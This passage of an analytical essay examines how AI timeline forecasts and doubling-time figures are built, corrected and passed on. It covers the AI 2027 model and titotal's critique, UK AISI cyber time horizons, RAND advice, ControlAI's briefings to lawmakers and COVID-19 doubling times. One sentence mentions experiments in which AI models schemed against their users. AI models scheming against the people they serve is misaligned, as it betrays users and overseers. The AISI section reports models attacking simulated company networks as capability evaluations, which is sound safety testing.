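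AI Futures Project's public explanation, *Beyond The Last Horizon*, made the assumption easier to miss. It introduced the use of time horizons by describing a straight line on a graph as a great place for a forecast to start. A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. A reader who pictures that line and then sees a date in 2027 has no reason to suspect that nearly half of the simulation's runs use a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

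### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym examined the model and its code in June 2025. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected first to the choice of curve. Many different curves are superexponential, and Lifland and Jurkovic had put 40% to 45% of their probability on one particular curve without writing out its equation. titotal derived it from the code:

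H(t) = H0 · (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Here H0 is the starting time horizon and α is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, 0.1 in the model. The bracket reaches zero at t = T0/α, where the time horizon becomes infinite. For later dates the formula gives complex numbers. When titotal entered 2030, the resulting horizon had a negative real part and an imaginary part.

titotal acknowledges that a formula can fail outside its range and still be a good approximation within it, but the approximation then needs support, and titotal found AI 2027's arguments weak. AI 2027 suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. A working month is 20 times a working day, or 4.3 doublings, so the 10% rule makes the later step take 36% less time. titotal doubted that this was true of people, and even more that it was true of AI, which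 has far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. The recent speed-up in METR's data could equally be a new, faster exponential or a temporary burst. AI 2027 also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this weakens the case for acceleration. If earlier models waited longer for release, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the release dates.

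titotal's best-known objection concerns the starting value. Replace 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the ten-year threshold moves from 37 months to just under 45. A 60-billion-fold cut in AI's present ability delays the superhuman coder by eight months. When a Reddit user tried this in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, because runs with exponential growth do respond to the starting value.

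The critique also found that the code differed from the explanation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores, which put human-level performance between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation instead used date ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal wrote that the write-up omitted these ranges, then withdrew the claim because they appeared in a table. The fit also depended on an assumed ceiling for the scores. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve implied that progress on RE-Bench was nearly over.

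A graph on the *AI 2027* website had a similar problem. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, both members of the project, nevertheless cited new METR results near that curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call".

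titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, and both matched it about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other reached a few months. Across six such stories, the superhuman coder arrived anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. titotal endorsed none of them and declined to offer a forecast. In the two fastest, it arrived in mid-2026 by one of the AI 2027 model's thresholds, but that date has passed without a superhuman coder.

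### What the forecasters conceded and what they rejected

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the group's views as of early December 2025, accepts several of these points. The forecasters withdrew the argument about release dates, agreed that the published graph should have come from the model, and said the RE-Bench step had little purpose and was partly a result of time pressure. They had also found another mistake in the graph, whose code made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

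The most consequential concession came from running the model backwards. titotal had found that its speed-up formula implied AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug. The code interpolated between the multipliers 1.1 and 8.5, so halfway to the superhuman coder algorithmic progress ran at

1.1 · (8.5/1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

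times the starting year's rate. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1:

1 + 0.1 · (7.5/0.1)^0.5 = 1.87

In the exponential case with Lifland's medians, the corrected version gives about 50 calendar months instead of 40. In the full simulation, the correction moved the median by nine months. The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together, the corrections and improvements moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

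The forecasters now think the 45% probability they gave to faster-than-exponential growth was too low. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, as Kwa and colleagues had also argued. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the time horizon must start growing faster than exponentially before it is reached. The forecasters add in their reply that very long tasks all depend on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at one should improve at many.

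The argument from infinity is sound on its assumptions, but it doesn't fix when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland tested his own intuitions without looking at what they implied for the formula. He thought each doubling took 7% less effort than the last between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, but his answers implied 30% between weeks and years. By his estimates, a constant 10% therefore accelerates progress too much early on and too little later. The forecasters found no better curve that was similarly simple, so they kept a constant rate but changed the median to 8%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that change alone would move the infinite horizon from 45 months to 56.

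The forecasters' answer to the nanosecond test is better than the test first suggests, and on their reading the curve behaves sensibly. They argue that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. If the horizon starts at 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the first doubling should take 5 months instead of 4.5, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If it starts at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes 16 years and the horizon becomes infinite after 163 years.

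But the program did not make that adjustment, so users who changed one input without knowing that they should change another got a nonsensical result with no warning. A formula lets readers test an assumption only if its authors have built in the links between the parameters. Here the authors knew about the most important link but had not built it into the program.

GPT-5 offered an early check of the doubling time. It had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point of the timelines model. Counting from Claude's release in February, this implies a doubling time of about seven months. The reply says that counting from the forecast's publication on 1 April gives about four months, but its calculation uses an interval of 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August. The correct interval is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time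 of 5.3 months. Two data points are too few to establish the doubling time, but both correct figures are longer than the model's 4.5 months.

### The case for a flawed model

titotal's larger complaint was about use. People were making life decisions on the strength of a "shoddy toy model" whose charts looked like rigorous research. titotal gives no count of such people, and visits to a website don't show how readers changed their beliefs. The critique recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty and actions that won't do great harm if a forecast turns out to be badly wrong.

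The forecasters reply that everyone has to make some assumption about when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to start law school is implicitly betting on how long legal careers will last, and someone who ignores AI is assuming that advanced AI is far away. So the forecasters would rather combine a poor model with intuition than rely on intuition alone. They compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though no game predicts the war.

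This is a good argument for stating probabilities, but it doesn't show that this model's probabilities are better than a considered guess. Lifland's own record gives some reason to doubt that they are, because his overall median was 2030 when the model gave him medians of 2027 and 2028, and the corrections later moved the model towards his judgement.

Their argument about correction has more evidence behind it. Because the code was public, a stranger could find the wrong behaviour, the forecasters could trace it to a missing subtraction, and everyone could see that the error had shifted the forecast by nine months. No one could do that with a date based on intuition alone. However, the checker had to be able to read code, since the write-up contained hardly any equations. The page also didn't include the warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" until December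 2025, eight months after the scenario had reached its audience.

### How the dates moved

Lifland had already changed the model in May 2025, partly in response to Johnson. Better treatment of diminishing returns in software research added 13 months to the time-horizon median. A new rule that makes superexponential growth more likely as horizons lengthen added five months. Replacing the fixed 10% with an interval added only one month, but this is weak evidence about how much the parameter matters, because spreading values around the same centre need not move a median much, while changing the centre would.

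At the end of 2025 the group replaced the whole model. The new one forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table tracks median forecasts for different milestones. The first three rows come from the time-horizon method, while the rows from December 2025 to August 2026 show the forecasters' own medians.

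| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: August 2027 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: February 2029 |
| December 2025, after corrections | Superhuman coder | Lifland: November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
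| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely during 2027 |

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) complains of substantial errors in news reports about the new model. The model's website had opened with Lifland's parameters, and the group switched the default to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. Most visitors will take whichever person's guesses load first as the model's forecast.

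The move towards earlier dates began with AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo's median moved more than a year earlier and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and disagreements about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. titotal had raised the problem with superexponential growth 14 months earlier.

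They added two other ways of setting the threshold, one from company revenue and one from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method has three parameters and fits on one line:

t = T · log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

U_now is present uplift, U_AC is the uplift that marks an automated coder, and T is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U_now, 20 for U_AC and 5 months for T. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes 21 months, giving May 2028. Readers can see which number to dispute. An Anthropic staff survey put present uplift at 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would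 move the date to spring 2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace. The figure varied with the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category, which they considered a better guide, gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. The forecasters graded themselves and chose the weights, but they published their method and reported a shortfall. The scenario was deliberately faster than most of its authors' median forecasts, so progress somewhat behind it does not by itself mean the model failed.

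The forecast faced a harder test in November 2026, when METR, after working inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive distribution, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

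They responded by presenting several simple extrapolations alongside the full model. Most of these extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A superhuman AI researcher is a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. For the full model, they discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7 and took the median of the rest, which was February 2027. They got later dates when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

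Discarding runs is a legitimate way to update on new evidence, but here it keeps only runs from the tail of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. The input is a single estimate for one company. The post acknowledges that it was published quickly and may contain errors. It also calls for a pause or substantial slowdown in frontier development, so its authors want readers to act on the date.

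In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought much of the evidence had been visible for months and that people were updating on it late.

### Detail and accuracy

Every event added to a scenario makes the complete story less probable. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, Lifland said of the scenario that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones let people work through the consequences. Adding a parameter to a model, however, need not make its forecast worse if the parameter captures something real and the forecaster can estimate it.

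In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that allowed a numerical comparison, complex methods increased forecast error by 27% on average. Green and Armstrong advise clients who want accuracy to accept forecasts only from simple procedures supported by evidence.

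They call a method "simple" if a decision-maker can understand it, how it uses earlier knowledge, and how its parts relate to one another and to the decision. A long list of additions can be simple in this sense even when a short equation is not. The time-horizon method nearly meets this definition, since a patient reader can reproduce its main steps on paper, but its feedback from AI research is much harder to follow. The later changes added labour pools and a stock of past research, and titotal judged that such additions make a model worse when the data are sparse and noisy.

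We can't learn from the review how large the penalty is for AI timelines, because it measured error against known outcomes and no one yet knows when a superhuman coder will arrive. We also can't use simplicity to choose between titotal's two curves, which both have three parameters and fit the past equally well but differ by an infinite amount in 2030. The AI Futures forecasters add that if they leave out an important process, such as AI speeding up its own development, they have to adjust for it afterwards by intuition, which readers can't inspect.

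The surprise of November 2026 is some evidence for both sides. The detailed model gave the reported acceleration very little chance, so its extra detail had not produced a well-calibrated forecast of the process it was meant to represent. But a plain seven-month doubling time includes no acceleration, so its user could have corrected only the doubling time and could not have told whether AI or something else had changed it.

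## Official reports and briefings on AI trends

Ministers and legislators often get AI forecasts from official documents that repeat other people's figures, and the writers decide which caveats to include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has the widest official backing of these documents. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report was published in February 2026, draws on evidence from before December 2025, and makes no policy recommendations.

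### Doubling times and scenarios in one chapter

For software work, Bengio and colleagues apply METR's seven-month doubling time to the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. They put the present length at about 30 minutes and expect it to reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continues. Close to these numbers, they give the main caveats about METR's tasks and warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. They are less careful in the list of key developments near the front, where they use "reliably" to describe an 80% success rate on some half-hour programming tasks.

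"By 2030" could also mean by the start or the end of that year, which makes a large difference. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 58 hours (about seven working days) at the end of 2029 and 190 hours (more than a working month) at the end of 2030. The chapter also contains a scenario called "progress continues", in which AI can do many month-long professional tasks in 2030. Readers could mistake "days" and "a month" for different forecasts, although the same trend reaches both within a year of each other.

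The doubling time was already out of date when it was published, because METR had reported faster recent growth in January. A later British estimate of the doubling time for METR's 80% horizons was 4.2 months. At that rate, the four-year figure would be about 1,400 hours, or eight working months.

The scenario comes from a set of four that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed with the chapter's writers:

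- Progress stalls. AI does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support.
- Progress slows. AI systems are useful assistants that cannot robustly learn new skills.
- Progress continues. They resemble expert collaborators who need only high-level direction.
- Progress accelerates. They match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own.

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. Each has a historical parallel. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially. Presenting the scenarios together shows policymakers that progress could plateau, which a doubling time does not. But a legislator who reads that stagnation and superhuman performance are both plausible learns little about how much to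 revise their expectations.

The chapter gives probabilities for one route to acceleration. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). A minister can use these figures to compare risks and to see how much the two groups disagree.

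Bengio and colleagues explain why forecasting AI progress is hard. A steady average can hide a sudden jump in one ability. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Nobody can reliably predict when a given ability will appear, and the link between test scores and real-world performance is poorly understood. There is also little evidence on how much AI will speed up its own development. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios.

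### The arithmetic of algorithmic efficiency

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. Bengio and colleagues cite an improvement of about three times a year, though the rate could be anywhere from two to six times. The table shows how each rate compounds over four years and how long it takes to halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance.

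| Yearly gain | Gain over four years | Computing power needed halves every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 times | 12 months |
| 3 times | 81 times | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 1,296 times | 4.6 months |

Yet Bengio and colleagues write that progress "at the upper bound" would let models match present capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. At six times a year, the gain would pass 100-fold in under 31 months. A 10- to 100-fold gain over four years works out to 1.8 to 3.2 times a year, roughly the lower half of their range.

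They give no derivation or explanation. They may have assumed that progress will slow, since they note elsewhere that experts disagree about how long it can last, or they may have used "upper bound" to describe a calculation for more ordinary rates.

The difference matters to anyone drafting a law based on computing power. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. After four years of sixfold annual gains, a developer could reach the same performance with about 8 × 10^22. A legislator who relied on the published 100-fold figure would expect 10^24, and a threshold set there would miss equally capable models trained with a tenth of that amount.

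The chapter's forecasts of computing power have a similar problem. The opening summary says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few paragraphs later, the figure is about 3,000-fold, if growth continues at fivefold a year. Since 5^3 is 125 and 5^5 is 3,125, the figures would agree if one covered three years and the other five, but the summary gives no starting date. Stating the yearly rate and the start and end dates would have let readers without technical knowledge notice the discrepancy.

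### The British cyber estimate and its revisions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body, established in 2023, that tests advanced AI systems. Policymakers are among the intended readers of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In May 2026 it explained how its estimate of progress in hacking had changed, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI estimates 80% time horizons much as METR does, using tasks that require an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. Human experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert estimates of how long the others take.

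In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends.

The table shows what each doubling time implies. The last column starts from 16 minutes, AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025. Ministers used the four-month figure in April 2026.

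| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to go from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 23 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 20 months |

Someone who remembered only the eight-month doubling time would have expected AI to handle day-long hacking tasks around the end of 2028. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a time horizon, and humans have been timed on only a few of them. Still, the eight-month figure was badly misleading for even the next six months.

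AISI handled the revision well in most respects. Its May post opened with the old estimate, the new one and the two models that had outperformed both, and it called February's figure an acceleration. AISI did not replace the 4.7-month estimate with a third, because it could not tell whether the new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It reported that leaving out any single model would move the pre-Mythos estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so one unusual model is unlikely to have caused the change from eight months.

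But AISI gives no starting date for the data behind the November estimate. As with METR's figures, some of the change could come from fitting data from a different period. The February estimate was also internal, so a reader outside government could have kept using the eight-month figure until the spring.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Without this limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. But the resulting estimates understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. They may also understate how fast time horizons are growing, since AISI finds that recent models gain the most from extra tokens.

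AISI supplements the time horizons with results from two simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over the other in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Both networks are small and have no active defenders. A minister may find "it broke into the simulated company six times out of ten" easier to interpret than a doubling time, because it describes an event. But this result doesn't show a rate of change, so it can't replace the trend.

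### How the number travelled

AISI explains one of its time horizons in a 42-word sentence that covers the test setup, the token limit, the success rate and the kind of task. In April 2026, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* used eight words, with none of these details, to say that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months before.

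That sentence attributes the estimate to AISI but omits the success rate and the token limit. It also refers to "capabilities" in general, although the estimate covers only the length of certain hacking tasks. It gives a doubling time of four months, while AISI's February estimate was 4.7. Ministers may have rounded down or taken account of the newest models, which AISI had just tested. The difference matters because doubling every four months gives 64-fold growth over two years, while doubling every 4.7 months gives about 34-fold.

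Computer Weekly repeated the claim about "frontier model capabilities" to its technology industry readers. In *AI cyber threats government issues stark warning to UK businesses*, Bira, an association of independent retailers, passed the claim on to small shops but again limited it to "AI cyber capabilities". Within weeks, the figure had gone from government testers to ministers to shopkeepers.

The missing conditions hardly matter to a shopkeeper, because the sensible response is to install security updates and keep backups whether hacking ability doubles every four months or every eight. The letter also improved on most rules of thumb by giving the old figure beside the new one, which showed readers that the rate itself can change. An official would have much less basis for using the same sentence to predict when AI could attack a power grid. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction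 nor a fixed law, and that its results don't show how models would perform against well-defended systems.

Some of that caution was also missing in Parliament. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, "with continued growth almost certain". AISI says in its May post that its evidence cannot show how the pace of progress will change, though the minister may have been drawing on other work or adding a personal judgement.

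In Westminster Brief's *AI superintelligence*, a peer tells the Lords that a key finding of the International AI Safety Report was that capabilities were improving "more quickly than anticipated". But Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that developments had been largely consistent with the rapid progress described a year earlier. The peer may have meant an earlier edition or one of its interim updates. A claim that progress was "faster than expected" is hard to check unless the speaker also says what was expected.

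The Australian government's summary of the findings, *International AI safety report 2026*, also repeats the scenarios, including the possibility that progress could slow or plateau before 2030. A list of scenarios takes longer to state than a doubling time, but a summariser can shorten it without reducing it to a single confident prediction.

### Advice to government readers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Gopal Sarma, Sunny Bhatt, Michael Jacob and Rachel Steratore, reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published the review in April 2026. Three of its eight recommendations are about how decision-makers should use forecasts.

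Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to construct scenarios, not to optimise plans around a single date. They want governments to prepare for short AI timelines the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on the war's probability. This is sensible for plans that cost little to draw up. It helps less with expensive measures, because a finance ministry choosing between a flood barrier and an AI emergency reserve needs some idea of how likely each disaster is.

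They also recommend that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers let a government act on a trend without having to predict its exact speed, but they must be observable. METR's task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours in May 2026, and the share of AI research that AI automates is visible mainly to AI companies. A government would also have to specify a success rate, since AI could complete a three-week project once in ten attempts years before it did so nine times in ten.

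Their third proposal is to ask conditional questions about how a forecast would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements. A minister who hears only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

A formula has a clear advantage over a rule of thumb such as a seven-month doubling time when policymakers want to estimate a policy's effect, because it can include a variable that the policy would change. If computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the rates that Bengio and colleagues use, then "effective" computing power, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year, or about 50,600-fold over four years. If export controls halved the yearly growth factor for computing power to 2.5, effective computing power would grow 7.5-fold a year and about 3,200-fold over four years,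 one-sixteenth as much. The calculation assumes that efficiency would improve just as fast with less computing power, which is doubtful because researchers need computing power to test new methods, but a minister can see this assumption and ask an expert about it.

The remaining recommendations concern the quality of the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want independent bodies to challenge the core assumptions of influential models, vary their inputs and compare their predictions with what happens. They say similar reasons justify such scrutiny in climate science and macroeconomics. A bug in the *AI 2027* model supports their case, since it shifted the forecast by nine months and was found only when a volunteer read the code. Sarma and colleagues also recommend drawing on more disciplines, testing AI outside the companies that build it, monitoring progress more than once a year and tracking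 how much AI research is done by AI systems.

Their review also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stayed the same, different framings of the question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Since wording affects specialists' answers this much, a legislator should want to see the exact question behind any date.

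Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the review's first draft. The human researchers checked the text and corrected errors, including references to papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction. However, the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the researchers argue in the review that forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The drafting method is a larger concern for the review's summary of the literature than for its recommendations, because readers can assess the arguments behind the recommendations for themselves.

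### Forty-five minutes with a legislator

An adviser briefing a legislator in person may have less than an hour, which leaves less room for caveats than a written report. Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) is an advocate's account of her own campaign, and she had no comparison group.

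She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and some members of the Lords had none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and someone who believes this may not care about AI doubling times.

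García Martínez argues that legislators need a message they can repeat to colleagues and constituents in their own words. In her experience, dense technical detail may persuade them during the meeting, but they soon forget it. This favours rules of thumb over formulas, although the talking points she describes don't include a doubling time. She relies instead on a statement about extinction risk signed by prominent scientists and company heads, opinion polls, comparisons with bridges and medicines, and experiments in which AI models schemed against their users.

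By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that advisers should say how certain each claim is and admit when a subject is outside their expertise. Candour stands out, she writes, because parliament is full of lobbyists who sound confident. She also recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Sarma and colleagues' conditional questions are meant to answer that.

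ControlAI measures success by public support. One in three of the legislators in the 2025 account backed its campaign, and Andrea, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, later reported over 200 parliamentarians briefed and more than 110 supporters. But support is weak evidence that legislators understood the briefings, because they can sign a statement without understanding the evidence for it, or understand the evidence and decline to sign. Later signatures are even weaker evidence, since García Martínez says the campaign began to spread through introductions from colleagues once it had 40 or 50 supporters. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts results such as an amendment sponsored by 11 members of Parliament, which also measure influence rather than understanding.

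One of her stories is a good argument for testing formats properly, because it shows that people who know a legislature well can still misjudge how its members will respond to a message. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and members of Parliament, all of them said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians eventually did.

None of the evidence from these reports, letters and briefings comes from a controlled test on readers. Bengio writes in his foreword that the new scenarios and forecasts are meant to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. Researchers could test this by giving the four scenarios to one group of officials and the seven-month doubling time to another, then asking both groups what they expect by 2030, how sure they are and which policies they would choose.

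## Doubling times and models before British ministers in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the same advisers gave British ministers both doubling times and mathematical models. Epidemic forecasts can be checked within weeks, unlike AI forecasts for 2030. A public inquiry later collected the advisers' papers, heard evidence from advisers and ministers, and published extracts from the chief scientist's private notebooks. The parallel with AI is loose, because infections can double in days and a government can slow them by ordering people to stay at home.

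SPI-M-O, a group of epidemic modellers from several universities, agreed joint estimates and passed them to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired SAGE with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. They also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson.

### Three days or six

The first estimates were for China. On 10 February 2020, SPI-M-O (2020) put the doubling time in Hubei province at three to five days. On 2 March, its best estimate for Wuhan, Hubei's capital, was four to six days. In mid-March, SAGE was assuming about five to six days for Britain. After British hospitals began to fill, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), dated 20 March, put the doubling time for cases in intensive care at an estimated three to five days. Three days later, SAGE's estimate was three to four days.

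Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period. Over 12 days, cases grow fourfold if they double every six days, and 4 × 4, or 16-fold, if they double every three. The last column below starts from the 590 cases Britain had reported by about 12 March and assumes a constant growth rate.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 days | 590 cases after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 4 times | 19,000 |
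| 4 days | 8 times | 107,000 |
| 3 days | 16 times | 604,000 |

The middle row is probably the most accurate. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, estimated in a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the doubling time in mid-March had been 3.7 to 4.2 days. If he is right, a planner who assumed six days would have expected about half the growth that occurred over 12 days, and one who then switched to three days would have expected about twice the actual growth.

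Ferguson's statement also shows how easily people can get doubling times backwards. He describes a critic as believing that advisers "underestimated" the doubling time before 16 March. The charge against them was that they had underestimated the speed of the epidemic, which means they had overestimated the doubling time. A growth rate avoids this confusion because a bigger number means faster growth.

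The error came mainly from delayed data. SPI-M-O said on 20 March that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect intensive-care admissions. By the same reasoning, that day's admissions reflected infections from about 28 February to 6 March. Fast growth was probably under way when SPI-M-O issued its 2 March statement, but it could not yet be seen in hospital figures. The format of the estimates also contributed. Both of SPI-M-O's early ranges included a doubling time of four days, but anyone who remembered only "five to six days" would have missed that faster possibility.

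The date of the correction is in dispute. Vallance told a House of Commons committee in July 2020 that SAGE called for the remaining restrictions on 16 or 18 March, when the modellers saw that the doubling time had fallen. The written record suggests a later date, because the shorter estimates appear in the papers of 20 and 23 March, and Johnson announced the lockdown on the 23rd. Outsiders could not follow the change as it happened, because the government did not publish *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the record of the 23 March meeting, until 29 May. Parliament's science office, POST (2020), later explained SPI-M-O's 2 March statement, warning readers that it was already weeks old. It defined a doubling time clearly and gave the estimate of four to six days for Wuhan.

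To turn a doubling time into a deadline, a minister also needs to know hospital capacity and how long measures take to work. SPI-M-O supplied all three on 20 March. It thought London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, even if the government acted that day. If measures take two weeks to work, admissions grow fivefold in that time if they double every six days and 25-fold if they double every three.

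Whitty described another problem that better data would not have solved. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (transcript, *22 November 2023*, 2023) that people could not conceptualise how 590 cases and 10 deaths would turn into very large numbers so quickly. Experiments have found the same difficulty in other people. Even at the incorrect estimate of six days per doubling, cases multiply 32-fold in a month, so a minister who fully understood that figure would still have had good reason for alarm.

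Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, similarly concludes in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that by mid-March ministers had clear and compelling advice that exponential growth would probably cause an unacceptable loss of life. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports her estimate that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. That number also comes from a model, and it estimates the effect of the delay, regardless of what caused it.

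The models available in early March did not cover lockdowns in detail. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, quotes John Edmunds, one of the modellers, who said that SPI-M-O was slow to examine them and that he had not been sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers could learn nothing about a policy from a model that left it out, however much they varied its parameters.

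### A doubling every seven days

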